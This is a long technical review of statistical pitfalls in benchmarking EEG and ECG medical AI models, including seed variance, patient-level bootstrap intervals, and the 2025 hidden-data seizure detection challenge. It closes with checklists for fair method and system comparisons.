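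Readers who disagree with the 2020 penalty for false alarms can recalculate the ranking with a different one. In the 2025 challenge, SeizureTransformer had a sensitivity of 37% and 1.34 false alarms a day, while HySEIZa v1 had 60% and 13. Without the channel penalty, SeizureTransformer wins by 34 to 28 under the 2020 false-alarm penalty, but HySEIZa v1 wins by 47 to 36 if each daily false alarm subtracts only one point. The lower penalty might suit a hospital where technicians review the flagged parts of a recording later, and the higher one a family that has to get up for every alarm.

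## Whether the difference is larger than chance

A model may score highest by luck, even in a fair and fully reported comparison. The ranking might have changed with different patients in the test set or different random weights at the start of training. Knowing that model A scored higher than model B is useful only if A would probably score higher again if the comparison were repeated.

### Patients, splits and seeds

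Chance affects a score in three main ways:

| Source | What varies | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Test patients | Some people's recordings are easier to classify than others' | Resample the test patients |
| Split | Different people remain for training and validation | Repeat the experiment with new splits |
| Seed | The random starting weights and the order of the training examples | Retrain with new seeds |

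In *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning*, Del Pup, Zanola and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100,000 small EEG networks to study how data splits affect scores. They divided people into ten groups and tested on each group in turn. Scores on the easiest and hardest groups often differed by more than 30 points, particularly in diagnosing Parkinson's and Alzheimer's disease. The Parkinson's data came from 81 people, so each group had about eight, and two or three more wrong diagnoses are enough to cause a difference that large.

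They also kept the test group fixed and changed only how they divided the other people between training and validation. This changed their largest network's Parkinson's scores by more than 40 points in some cases, while the smallest network's scores usually stayed within 20 points. Some splits favoured one architecture over another, so the winner can depend on which split is used.

A result from a single seed can be just as misleading. Jeon and colleagues measured how pre-training changed LaBraM's fine-tuned AUROC on TUSL, where the task is to detect slowing of the EEG. With one seed, pre-training lowered AUROC by 0.060, but over five seeds the average gain was 0.059, with a standard deviation of 0.075. Even that average is uncertain, since a 95% confidence interval calculated from these figures runs from about −0.05 to +0.16, which includes zero.

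The meaning of a ± figure depends on what changed between runs. On TUSL, each seed also drew a new split, so the 0.075 includes some variation between patients. On the motor imagery dataset BCI IV 2a, the split stayed fixed. CBraMod's gain was 0.102 with one seed and 0.052 ± 0.030 over five, but all five runs tested on the same two people, so the 0.030 covers only variation in training. On a fixed split, a frozen pre-trained model with a linear probe can score exactly the same at every seed, so the spread can be zero even when the test includes very few people.

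A lucky seed can also make guessing look like a discovery. *Leakage-Audited Benchmarking Reveals Limited Evidence for Cross-Subject Auditory-Evoked EEG Vowel Perception Decoding* (2026) tested whether a model can tell from EEG which vowel a person is hearing. EEGNet averaged 20.0% over five seeds, about the same as guessing, but single seeds ranged from 18.3% to 23.6%. Each run covered 1,094 trials from 16 people. A team that ran only the best seed and treated the trials as independent would have found a result three standard errors above chance. (The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the score that an unlimited number of tests would give.)

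Repeating everything many times takes a lot of computing. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, approximated this ideal experiment with 51 times less computing by varying several sources of chance together in each run. This came closer to the ideal than varying fewer sources did. For EEG, varying the sources together means drawing a new split whenever the seed changes. *Separating Diagnosis from Disease Representation* (2026) does this with three seeds, each with its own test group of 20% of the people, and no person is in more than one group.

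### Why thousands of windows can amount to twenty observations

A 25-minute EEG recording gives 300 five-second windows, so 20 people provide 6,000. If the windows were independent, an accuracy of 70% would have a standard error of only 0.6 percentage points.

Windows from one person are not independent, especially when the label is a diagnosis, because all of them then have the same label. Whatever makes the person's EEG unusual also affects most of their windows. When Del Pup and colleagues tested their networks on one person at a time, the networks got nearly every window wrong for some people. Another hundred windows from such a person would add almost no information about how the model will do on the next patient.

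A standard formula, which *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies to tests of language models, estimates how much information is lost:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of windows per person, and ICC (intraclass correlation) measures how similar the results are within one person, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Dividing the number of windows by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent observations. The table shows this calculation for the 6,000 windows.

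| ICC | Equivalent independent observations | Standard error of a 70% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 | 0.6 points |
| 0.1 | 194 | 3.3 points |
| 0.5 | 40 | 7.3 points |
| 1 | 20 | 10.2 points |

Even a weak within-person correlation of 0.1 makes the effective sample size 97% smaller than the number of windows. For a diagnosis, the correlation is likely to be high, so the effective sample size of the 6,000 windows is far closer to 20 than to thousands. The correlation may be lower for sleep staging or motor imagery, since each person contributes examples of every class.

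The same problem occurs in reading tests for language models, which ask several questions about each passage. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated the standard error for one such test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the grouping of questions by passage made the standard error three times as large.

Tibermacine, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional VAE for personalized neurofeedback in cognitive training*, report 93% accuracy at distinguishing seven healthy people from seven with orthopaedic impairments. They calculated confidence intervals and p-values from 1,344 one-second windows. An accuracy of 93% has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points if the windows are independent, but about 7 points if each of the 14 people counts once. Confidence intervals also can't correct for two other problems in the study: the split allowed the same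 people to appear in both the training and test sets, and the two groups came from separate datasets recorded with different equipment.

One simple remedy is to count each person once. *Is Limited Participant Diversity Impeding EEG-based Machine Learning?* (2025) takes the majority answer over each person's windows, then averages over people. The reasons given are that doctors had labelled people, not windows, and that the result better reflects how well a model diagnoses new patients.

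### The paired bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary by repeatedly drawing new samples from the patients already in the test set. To compare two models on the same patients:

1. Save both models' predictions for every test patient.
2. Draw as many patients as the test set has, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all. Keep all of a patient's windows together.
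3. Score both models on this sample and subtract one score from the other.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 1,000 times.
5. Sort the differences and discard the lowest and highest 2.5%. The rest form a 95% confidence interval for the lead.

If the interval excludes zero, the choice of test patients alone would not easily explain the lead. Step 2 has to draw whole patients, just as *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, draws whole groups of related questions. Drawing single windows would again overstate the precision, as counting all 6,000 windows did.

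Many readers instead check whether the two models' separate confidence intervals overlap. This check misses real differences, for two reasons. Suppose two fictitious models, A and B, each have a score with a standard error of 3 points, so each 95% interval extends 5.9 points either way. The table shows how far ahead A must be to pass each check.

| Check | Lead needed |
|---|---|
| The two 95% intervals do not overlap | 11.8 points |
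| The difference is significant, with separate patients for each model | 8.3 points |
| The difference is significant, with the same patients and a correlation of 0.8 | 3.7 points |

The first reason is that the overlap check allows for A's score being too high by nearly two standard errors while B's is too low by as much, which is much rarer than either error alone. In simulations from *Contrasting Diversity Values*, 95% intervals from identical populations failed to overlap only about 0.5% of the time, so the check is about ten times as strict as the usual 5% test. Intervals of 84% came closest to matching the 5% test.

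Pairing is the second reason. A patient with a noisy recording tends to lower both scores, and subtracting one from the other removes that shared effect. Miller gives the formula, in which SE is a standard error and r the correlation between the two models' scores:

SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

The test can detect a smaller lead when the models tend to do poorly on the same patients. Model A's three-point lead still fails all three checks in this example.

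Berger and colleagues recommend paired comparisons for ECG models, and they resampled their test sets 1,000 times. But they publish a separate interval for each model and treat overlapping intervals as a tie. By that rule, MERL and D-BETA tie on the broad diagnostic groups of PTB-XL in the paper's February 2026 version, where MERL scores 0.903 (interval 0.896 to 0.910) and D-BETA scores 0.893 (0.885 to 0.901). A correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the two scores would make the 0.010 difference significant. The scores of models tested on the same ECGs are probably more correlated than that, so MERL's lead on this task is likely real, though small.

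A bootstrap over test patients leaves out the variation from training. This is fine for a claim about two particular trained models, but a claim about the methods behind them also requires retraining, since another seed might give a different winner. The bootstrap is also unreliable with only a handful of patients, because it can only resample those patients.

### When a table makes many comparisons

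A significance test at the 5% level wrongly finds a difference between equally good models one time in 20. The main REVE table compares the model with ten others on nine datasets, which makes 90 comparisons. If all the models were equally good, four or five of these would still look significant on average.

The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 30 comparisons, a p-value has to be below 0.0017. This makes even one false finding unlikely, but it also hides many real differences.

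The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. For 30 tests, it sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/30, the second with twice that, the third with three times that, and so on. The largest p-value that is within its limit counts as significant, as do all the smaller ones. On average, at most about 5% of the significant results should then be false. Jeon and colleagues applied this correction to their 30 tests of whether pre-training improved fine-tuning, and the number of significant results fell from nine to five.

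More seeds would help as much as a better correction. If pre-training made no difference, all five seeds would still show a difference in the same direction 2 times in 32, or about 6% of the time. A test that uses only the direction of each result therefore can't reach the 5% level with five seeds, even before any correction. The correction should cover every comparison the team made, including unpublished ones, because selective reporting would otherwise make it too small.

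### PRISM's epilepsy test

The largest gain that Lahiri and colleagues report for their EEG model PRISM is in distinguishing patients with epilepsy from people who have similar attacks with other causes, such as fainting or psychological distress. The model has to do this using EEG recorded between attacks, when the differences are subtle. Doctors also find this hard, and according to figures the paper cites, up to a quarter of people diagnosed with treatment-resistant epilepsy turn out not to have it.

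The dataset covers 100 people with epilepsy and 100 with one of the other conditions. Specialists diagnosed them from video recordings, follow-up and response to treatment, so the labels should be good. Lahiri and colleagues trained on 170 people, validated on ten and tested on 20. The checkpoint pre-trained on the narrower corpus had a balanced accuracy of 0.484, slightly worse than guessing. The checkpoint whose corpus also included South Asian recordings scored 0.607, a gain of 12.3 percentage points.

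If each of the 20 test patients counts once, the standard error of a score near 0.5 is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20), or about 0.11. The better score would then have a rough 95% interval from 0.39 to 0.82, which includes the score expected from guessing. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that such approximations are unreliable for samples this small, so the exact limits mean little.

Even a paired test would not show that the difference is larger than chance. A gain of 12.3 points is about two and a half patients out of 20. In the most favourable case, the better checkpoint classifies three patients correctly that the other gets wrong, and makes no new mistakes. If the two were equally good, all three disagreements would favour the same one a quarter of the time, so the p-value would be 0.25.

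The published scores must be based on units smaller than whole patients, though. With ten people in each group, counting each person once can only give multiples of 0.05, and neither 0.484 nor 0.607 is one. Lahiri and colleagues probably scored windows, which would give a patient partial credit. The gain could still be significant if the second checkpoint improved most patients' scores by a similar amount. The standard deviation of the changes across patients would have to be below about 26 points. Lahiri and colleagues call the improvement significant, but they report no results for single patients, no confidence interval and no repeated runs.

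The gain may be real, but the published evidence doesn't rule out chance. Rotating the test group so that each of the 200 people was in it once would have reduced the standard error of each score to about 3.5 points.

Even a confirmed gain would have two possible explanations. The better checkpoint may have learned more general features from varied data, as Lahiri and colleagues propose, or its extra pre-training data may just have resembled the test data. They acknowledge that all the test patients were South Asian, like the people in the extra data, and that this match may have helped. The extra data also included recordings from Natus machines, the make used in the test. A hospital in India could benefit either way, but a hospital elsewhere could expect the same gain only if the first explanation is correct.

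### How often papers leave out the uncertainty

Of the 28 ECG papers that Berger and colleagues surveyed, 12 (43%) gave no confidence intervals for their main results. Readers of those papers can't tell whether a one-point lead is larger than chance would likely produce.

*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined a neighbouring field, using 347 papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading conference on medical image analysis. Of these, 126 were about image classification and 221 were about segmentation, which means outlining structures such as organs or tumours. More than 80% of the papers claimed to outperform earlier methods, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers included a test of statistical significance.

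For papers with enough detail, the researchers calculated the probability that the second-best method was actually at least as good as the winner. Using a Bayesian approach, they started with no preference between the methods and updated based on the reported scores and the size of the test set. For classification, the calculation also needs the share of images that both methods got right. Papers seldom report this, so the researchers estimated it by running five networks on 12 other imaging tasks and used the median, 67%.

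Suppose one method classifies 75% of 500 images correctly and another 74%. If both are right on 67%, the first alone is right on 40 images and the second alone on 35. Only these 75 images help show which method is better, and a split of 40 to 35 is weak evidence that the first is. The probability that the second method is at least as good is about 28%. With 4,000 images and the same percentages, that probability falls to about 5%. The example is typical, since the median lead in the classification papers was one percentage point and the median test set had 500 images.

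| Type of paper | Papers analysed | Probability above 5% | Probability above 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 43 | 86% | 58% |
| Segmentation | 131 | 53% | 25% |

The 86% is the share of papers whose claim has more than a 5% chance of being false, not the share whose claim is false, and many of the winning methods may really be better. The estimates depend on the assumed agreement between methods, but the conclusion held when the researchers used higher and lower values. The classification formula also treats every image as independent. If several images came from one patient, the true probabilities of a false claim would probably be higher.

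The study covered papers on images, so its percentages can't be applied directly to ECG and EEG papers. ECG datasets can be large (PTB-XL has nearly 19,000 people), but the test set of APAVA, an Alzheimer's EEG dataset, has only four people. A similar study of signal papers could therefore find a smaller share of doubtful claims for ECG and a larger share for EEG.

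## What happens when models are tested on hidden patient data

Many of the problems described so far arise because the people who build a model also test it. They choose the recordings, the metric and the scores to publish. A hidden-data test takes these choices away from them.

### How a hidden-data test works

The organisers hold recordings that have never been released. Developers submit fully trained programs, and the organisers run them on the recordings and score every entry with the same software. Because the recordings are unreleased, overlap between the training and test data is very unlikely. Each team enters its own model, so no model does badly because a competitor tuned it poorly. If the organisers publish every result, a team can't hold back a bad one.

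The seizure detection challenge run by EPFL researchers accepted entries from December 2024 to mid-February 2025. Dan and colleagues asked for Docker images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run, so teams could take part without revealing their code. Each program received EEG from 19 electrodes, mostly in files of about an hour, and had to list when each seizure started and how long it lasted. Teams could train on any data, public or private. The organisers gave them the datasets TUSZ, Siena and CHB-MIT in the format defined by *SzCORE* (Dan, Pale and colleagues, 2024), which also standardises cross-validation and scoring.

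This kind of test takes the organisers a lot of computing time. Running the entries took 334 hours on graphics processors and almost 98,000 hours on ordinary processors, where a single algorithm, STORM, used half the time. Developers also can't fix errors that appear only on data they never see. If a program wrote no output for a recording, the organisers counted it as having found no seizures there. One version of an algorithm called NE Illusion 1 found no seizures and raised no false alarms, possibly because of a software fault, while another version raised 280 false alarms a day.

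### The 2025 seizure detection challenge

The recordings came from 65 patients at Filadelfia, a Danish epilepsy hospital, and lasted 4,360 hours in total. The patients' median age was 34, and eight were children. Three neurophysiologists marked the seizures independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They identified 398 seizures, at least one per patient.

Nineteen teams submitted 30 entries. The organisers could evaluate only 28, because one entry had a broken link and another crashed. Some teams entered several versions of a method, so the entries represent about 20 distinct algorithms.

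The winner, SeizureTransformer, had an F1 of 32% under the revised scoring, down from 43% in the first report. The median entry scored between 5% and 6%, and only seven entries exceeded 20%. Eleven entries raised more than 30 false alarms a day, while patients averaged about two seizures a day.

### Self-reported and hidden scores

Developers of 18 algorithms had reported F1 scores from their own tests, but SeizureTransformer's developers had not. The table compares 16 of these scores with the result of each algorithm's best version in the challenge.

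| Algorithm | Self-reported F1 | Challenge F1 | Sensitivity | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 80–90% | 3% | 75% | 163 |
| NE Illusion 1 | 82% | 3% | 69% | 158 |
| Random Forest | 80% | 5% | 5% | 1 |
| Channel-adaptive | 78% | 7% | 6% | 1 |
| STORM | 76% | 2% | 99% | 290 |
| Gradient Boost | 72% | 7% | 15% | 6 |
| DeepSOZ-HEM | 68% | 30% | 58% | 14 |
| S4Seizure | 62–70% | 27% | 49% | 7 |
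| HySEIZa | 66% | 24% | 60% | 13 |
| SeizFormer | 55% | 4% | 77% | 83 |
| EventNet | 22–52% | 14% | 60% | 20 |
| zhu-transformer | 11–51% | 19% | 46% | 24 |
| bRAWlstar | 29–45% | 5% | 49% | 46 |
| SD2025 | 43% | 5% | 70% | 86 |
| Band Powers | 39% | 4% | 37% | 50 |
| EEGWaveNet | 2–31% | 2% | 92% | 237 |

The self-reported scores were too high and almost useless for choosing between algorithms. The six algorithms with the highest self-reported scores all scored 7% or less in the challenge, while the next three scored between 24% and 30%. If we take the midpoint of each range, the rank correlation between self-reported and challenge scores is about −0.1.

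The developers who reported the widest ranges came closest to their challenge scores. For zhu-transformer and EEGWaveNet, the challenge score falls within the reported range, and for EventNet it is 8 points below the range. These ranges probably come from tests on several datasets. EventNet's developers would have claimed 52% if they had published only their best result.

SD2025 is the only entry built on an EEG foundation model that recurs in published comparisons. It uses LaBraM, and its two versions scored 2% and 5%. That isn't enough to judge LaBraM, because another team might have adapted it better or chosen a threshold that raised fewer alarms. But strong results on public benchmarks didn't guarantee a usable seizure detector.

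### Re-implementing published algorithms

Published papers have a similar problem. *Benchmark of EEG-based seizure detection algorithms with SzCORE* found 19 papers on algorithms that had learned from public data and were meant to work on new patients without calibration. The researchers re-implemented three of the algorithms and scored them under SzCORE's rules. The results differed significantly from the published ones. Sensitivity was above 90%, but precision was only 10% to 40%, so at least six in ten alarms were false. These figures imply an F1 between about 18% and 57%.

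Three algorithms are too few to show how common the problem is, and a mistake in re-implementing an algorithm can also lower its score. Others can look for such mistakes if the new code is released. Thuwajit, Samanos and Dan released theirs as *EEGWaveNet 2021*, a SzCORE-compatible version of a published detector. Like the three algorithms, the EEGWaveNet entry in the challenge had high sensitivity but produced a very large number of false alarms.

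The re-implementation study suggests that results may have varied between datasets because some contain more seizures than others. The effect of this difference on F1 can be calculated.

### How rare seizures lower F1

In the challenge, EventNet caught 60% of seizures and raised 20 false alarms a day. The table shows what a detector would score on four datasets if it had those same rates on each. Mohammadi and Zarei give the recording hours and seizure counts used for the first three.

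| Dataset | Seizures per day of recording | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TUSZ, test part | 64 | 66% | 63% |
| Siena | 8 | 19% | 29% |
| CHB-MIT | 5 | 13% | 21% |
| Challenge | 2 | 6% | 11% |

F1 falls even though the detector is equally good in every row, as with the rare condition in the ECG screening example. TUSZ has so many seizures per day because its creators selected recordings that contained them. Fifteen of the 20 algorithms in the challenge were trained on TUSZ data, so developers who tested on held-back TUSZ recordings would have got scores far above those they could expect on a hospital ward.

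EventNet's real results fit this explanation. Mohammadi and Zarei measured an F1 of 0.71 on TUSZ and 0.46 on Siena, compared with 0.14 in the challenge. Its sensitivity varied much less, from 55% on Siena to 60% in the challenge and about 65% on TUSZ, the last figure being implied by the published F1 and false alarm rate.

Seizures were rarer in the challenge data than in Siena, so EventNet's F1 would have dropped from 46% to about 24% even if its sensitivity and false alarm rate had stayed the same. By this estimate, rarer seizures account for about two thirds of the drop in F1 between the two datasets. The estimate is rough because Mohammadi and Zarei pooled their counts across patients, while the challenge averaged over patients.

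### What else could explain the gap

Different patients and equipment can change the false alarm rate. EventNet raised about seven false alarms a day on Siena and 20 a day in the challenge. The EEGNet detector that Mohammadi and Zarei trained on TUSZ also raised about seven a day on Siena, but 74 a day on CHB-MIT, which contains mostly recordings of children.

The algorithms also scored low outside the Danish hospital. Dan and colleagues ran the open-source entries on SeizeIT1, a private collection of continuous hospital recordings from KU Leuven in Belgium. The nine algorithms with published results on both datasets averaged 15% in Belgium and 14% in Denmark. EventNet scored 53% and zhu-transformer 48% on Siena, whose creators had selected which recordings to include.

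Scoring rules probably contributed too. The challenge organisers gave EventNet 53% on Siena, 7 points more than Mohammadi and Zarei did, although both teams used the same rules for matching alarms to seizures. The difference could be much larger if a developer had scored short windows from a set with equal numbers of seizure and non-seizure windows, because false alarms barely affect F1 in such a set.

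Tuning on public data could also lead developers to choose the wrong threshold. Their test recordings often came from the same dataset as their training recordings, and a threshold that works well with 64 seizures a day would be too low with two a day. The three versions of S4Seizure, which differ in their thresholds, raised about 2, 7 and 13 false alarms a day and had F1 scores of 27%, 27% and 22%. A different threshold can therefore greatly change the number of false alarms on a ward without changing F1 much.

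Selective reporting may explain some of the highest claims, but the challenge provides no evidence either way. To separate the causes, researchers would need to rescore each developer's original test with SzCORE to measure the effect of scoring, then run the same program on recordings from several hospitals to measure the effect of the data. Without both steps, the gap shows that self-reported scores predicted the challenge results poorly, but not why any one team's score was wrong.

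### Patients the leading algorithms missed

For 15 of the 65 patients, none of the five best algorithms detected any seizures. Most of these seizures were detectable, since only one of the 398 was missed by all 28 entries. The leading algorithms had achieved high F1 scores partly by raising few alarms, which led them to miss every seizure in some patients. The lay summary of *Quantifying the Generalization Gap in Seizure Detection* says that even the best models detected only about a third of seizures. This is true of the winner, but HySEIZa v1 detected 60%.

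Short seizures were harder to find. Seizures caught by fewer than a quarter of the algorithms had a median length of 48 seconds, compared with 118 seconds for those caught by more than three quarters. The algorithms rarely agreed on false alarms. For 91% of false alarms, fewer than a quarter of the algorithms made the same mistake. Requiring several algorithms to agree might therefore remove many false alarms, but it would also miss some short seizures.

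Dan and colleagues ranked the 28 entries patient by patient. HySEIZa v1 came first, with an average place of 9.3. DeepSOZ-HEM, a close third on F1, came second with 9.5, and SeizureTransformer averaged 12.0.

The difference between HySEIZa v1 and SeizureTransformer could easily be due to chance (p = 0.95), so the results for the 15 patients are better evidence that an algorithm with a good average can still fail completely on some patients. Even the best-ranked algorithm had an average place of 9.3 out of 28, so it was often well below the top.

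### What the ranking can support

The challenge supports claims about how well finished programs perform on patients like those at Filadelfia, but not claims about which method is better, because the teams used different training data. The 13 highest-scoring entries were all trained on TUSZ, and none of the five algorithms trained without it scored above 6%. Training on TUSZ didn't guarantee a good score, since STORM and SeizFormer also used it and did badly, but a team's choice of data may have mattered as much as its architecture.

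By contrast, *Evaluation of artificial intelligence systems for assisting neurologists* (Roy, Kiral and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier challenge in which participants could develop models on a platform without downloading the EEG recordings or accessing them directly. If every team has to train on the same recordings, a difference in score is better evidence about the method.

An algorithm's performance at one hospital may also not carry over to another. SeizUnet ranked second of the nine algorithms on the Belgian recordings, with an F1 of 32%, but fifth on the Danish ones, with 11%. It was trained on SeizeIT2, another collection from KU Leuven, which may have given it an advantage on the Belgian recordings. Most other algorithms' ranks changed little, and the rank correlation between the two hospitals was 0.82.

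The correlation with Siena was 0.73 and with TUSZ 0.54. Dan and colleagues take this as a sign that selected recordings predict hospital performance less well. The TUSZ figure is doubtful. They say they excluded algorithms trained on the dataset in question, which would leave only five for TUSZ, but the correlation covers 14.

The ranking is better supported than the conclusion that the winner, SeizureTransformer, surpassed earlier methods. SeizureTransformer had a sensitivity of 37% with 1.34 false alarms a day, compared with 12% and 1.44 for the winner of the 2020 challenge, but the two were tested on different recordings and under different scoring rules. Encevis, a commercial detector, had an F1 of 44% in another study with somewhat more lenient scoring. The 43% in the first report was close to that. The top score in the revised paper is 32%, but the paper still calls its best algorithms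 competitive with commercial ones. Settling whether they are would require running Encevis on the same hidden recordings.

The organisers have kept the benchmark open, so developers can still submit programs. This makes progress easier to track, but each published score gives developers a little information about the hidden patients. A team that submits many versions and keeps the best will gradually tune its program to these 65 people, even without seeing their EEGs. The organisers hope to add private recordings from other hospitals, which would make such tuning harder and show whether the ranking holds elsewhere.

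## What a fair comparison requires

A comparison of two models is fair if they differ only in what the claim is about. A method claim is about the architecture or the training objective, so everything else, including the training data, has to be the same. A system claim is about everything the builders put into the finished model, including their data, so only the test and the care taken in adapting each model have to be equal.

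| Difference between the models | Method claim | System claim |
|---|---|---|
| One learned from more recordings | Unfair | Fair |
| One learned from the test recordings | Unfair | Unfair |
| One comes with a better fine-tuning recipe from its builders | Unfair, unless the recipe is part of the method | Fair |
| The testers tried more settings for one of them | Unfair | Unfair |
| Only one can read a whole night's recording | Fair, if the claim is about the architecture | Fair |

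A method claim also has to state how the models are adapted. Jeon and colleagues distinguish the quality of a frozen representation, the gain over an untrained copy after fine-tuning, and performance after tuning each model separately. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. *Toward OpenEEG-Bench* (Guetschel, Aristimunha and colleagues, 2026) tested five EEG models on ten datasets, using a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. With the models frozen, BIOT averaged 19.1, ahead of CBraMod at 14.0 and LaBraM at 12.9. After full fine-tuning, BIOT came last with 22.9, while CBraMod reached 36.1 and LaBraM 31.2.

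### Testing a method claim

Suppose a laboratory wants to know which of two training objectives gives better EEG models. It could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the claim, the test datasets, the metrics and the tuning budget before training anything.
2. Assemble one pool of recordings and remove everyone who appears in the test data.
3. Pre-train the same architecture on this pool with each objective, using the same computing time. (For a claim about architecture, keep the objective the same and vary the architecture.)
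4. Allow the same number of tuning runs for each, in pre-training as well as in fine-tuning.
5. Fine-tune both on the same subject-disjoint splits, and make every choice on validation data.
6. Put an untrained copy through the same fine-tuning, with its own search for a learning rate.
7. Repeat with several seeds, then score the test data and calculate a paired interval for the difference.
8. Repeat with a second architecture if the claim should hold beyond the first, because the best objective in the experiment by Al-Masud and Strodthoff changed with the encoder.

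The sleep apnoea results in *BenchECG and xECG* show why the untrained copy matters. The task is to detect apnoea from overnight ECGs. The new model, xECG, uses a recurrent network called an xLSTM that can read long recordings, while its competitors read ten seconds at a time. xECG reached an AUROC of 0.932, compared with 0.702 for the best competitor. An xLSTM trained only on the labelled data reached 0.853, so about two thirds of the 23-point lead came without pre-training, probably from the longer input.

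A team can sometimes match training data without retraining the competing models. *MS-ECG-FM* trained an extra version of its own model on only the machine-written reports in MIMIC-IV-ECG, which the competing models had also used, and compared the models by linear probe, with a paired bootstrap that resampled patients. This takes one extra pre-training run instead of one per competitor and avoids the risk of training somebody else's model badly, but it doesn't make the tuning equal.

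Using the same corpus means using the same reports and labels as well as the same signals. When Al-Masud and colleagues tested ECG models that had been trained on text, they kept only the part that processes the signal. They note that training alongside other kinds of data still gives this part an advantage.

### Testing a system claim

A hospital choosing between finished models needs a different test:

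1. Name the task, the patients and the cost of each kind of mistake, and choose the metric to match.
2. Record the exact file used for each model.
3. Give every model the same adaptation budget, such as 20 training runs on the hospital's labelled recordings, starting from its builders' recommended settings.
4. Give a small network and a classifier on hand-made features the same budget.
5. Set each model's alarm threshold before the test.
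6. Run all of them on recordings that nobody has released, preferably from more than one hospital.
7. Publish every result, including crashes.

A fair comparison records the exact model file, because different models can share a name. Al-Masud and colleagues tested a 2024 model called ECG-JEPA. Filice and colleagues (2026), in *Looking Beyond Accuracy*, tested a different model of the same name, which another team had published in 2025. A reader comparing the two scores would not know from the name that they came from different models. Jeon and colleagues avoid this by listing the repository, file and revision of every public checkpoint. They also found that the released copy of EEGPT they used takes input at 250 samples a second, whereas the original model was trained at 256.

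The size of the tuning budget can affect the result. A budget of one run favours models that work well with default settings, and a large one favours models that need careful tuning. The hospital should choose a budget that its own staff could match.

If no unreleased recordings are available, the next best choice is a dataset first published after all the checkpoints were released. The model builders are unlikely to have trained on it, though some of its recordings may have circulated earlier under another name.

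### What a paper should report

Readers can judge either kind of comparison only if the paper gives enough detail. Each item below guards against a particular error.

| What to report | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Pre-training datasets, and any overlap with each test dataset | Rewarding a model for recordings it has already seen |
| The exact checkpoint | Confusing models or versions that share a name |
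| A dated list of test datasets, fixed before the first result | Choosing the datasets on which the new model wins |
| Every result, including failed runs and unsupported inputs | Averaging over only the convenient tasks |
| Subject-disjoint splits, or a reason for using others | Rewarding a model for recognising people |
| Confirmation that all choices used validation data | Reporting the setting with the luckiest test score |
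| The number of settings tried for each model | Tuning only the new model |
| Metrics for each task, including one that reflects false alarms | Hiding a useless detector behind a good average |
| Paired intervals that resample whole patients, and several seeds | Mistaking luck for an improvement |
| An untrained copy and a simple baseline | Crediting pre-training with what a simpler method can do |

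Most of these requirements are easy to meet. Jeon and colleagues point out that their recommendations, which include both kinds of baseline, need no new data and little computing. Choosing the datasets in advance is harder, because researchers often discover what to test along the way. After seeing their first results, Jeon and colleagues added four kinds of task and their rule for choosing layers on validation data. They disclose this and call the study exploratory, which is a reasonable substitute when a team has no advance plan.

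A failed run can change a ranking. Guetschel and colleagues reported that BIOT scored 14.5 on TUAB when frozen but −1.0 after fine-tuning, slightly worse than guessing. BIOT's builders published a balanced accuracy of 0.796, which would be about 59 on the same scale, so the fine-tuning probably failed. With 59 in place of −1, BIOT's average would rise from 22.9 to 29.0, moving it from last place to above EEGPT. Readers can spot the problem because the table shows each dataset separately.

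Training a model with several random seeds can't replace a confidence interval over patients. *BenchECG and xECG* reports p = 0.000001 for xECG's lead over the closest competing foundation model on sleep apnoea, with each model trained five times. That is strong evidence that xECG would win again after retraining, but not that it would win on other people, since the whole dataset has only 70 recordings.

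### Where published recommendations agree and conflict

Four teams have published recommendations or benchmark rules that cover parts of this list. The table shows what each team recommends or uses. A dash means the team's recommendations don't address the point.

| | Berger and colleagues (ECG) | Jeon and colleagues (EEG) | Lahiri and colleagues (EEG) | Guetschel and colleagues (EEG) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
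| Baselines | Untrained network | Untrained copy and band power | – | – |
| Classifier head | Linear | Linear when frozen, the model's own when fine-tuned | Results for every head | One linear layer for all |
| Choice of settings or training step | Validation data | Validation data | One rule for all models | Validation data |
| Uncertainty | Paired bootstrap intervals | Several seeds, with a note of what each one varies | – | – |
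| Test data | More clinical outcomes, some of them hidden | – | Subject-disjoint splits | Open datasets only |
| Pre-training corpus | – | – | An experiment that varies it | – |

All four teams object to comparing models that went through different tests. Most of the dashes mean that a team didn't address a recommendation, not that it disagreed, so a paper could follow most of the recommendations at once. No team covers the whole reporting list, and none asks for a list of datasets fixed in advance.

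The papers disagree most clearly about access to test data. Four of the ten datasets that Guetschel and colleagues used, including TUAB, require an application or an agreement. They want to phase these out because outsiders can't check results on data they can't obtain. Berger and colleagues argue that many of the most valuable ECG outcomes exist only in hospital records, and that hospitals should run submitted models on them without releasing the data. Strodthoff (2024), in *Open Science to Foster Progress in Automatic ECG Analysis*, leans towards openness. He regrets that other researchers can't reproduce results from closed hospital datasets, and he asks that anyone releasing a dataset also publish fixed splits, label sets and target metrics.

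Each side is right about a different kind of test. A test of a method needs open data so that other laboratories can repeat and vary it. A test of a finished system needs recordings that the model can't have learned from, and hiding the data is the surest way to provide them. To reduce the loss of transparency that comes with hidden data, Berger and colleagues suggest that the hospital publish how it selected patients and assigned labels, and let outsiders audit the process where possible.

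The teams also disagree about classifier heads. Guetschel and colleagues attach one linear layer to every model so that differences in score reflect the pre-trained part. Lahiri and colleagues want results for every head because they found that the head alone could change PRISM's score by 15 points. Testing three heads on five models and ten datasets takes 150 training runs, compared with 50 for one head. Using one head for the main result and a second as a check would be a sensible compromise for a method claim. The builders' own head is the natural choice for a system claim.

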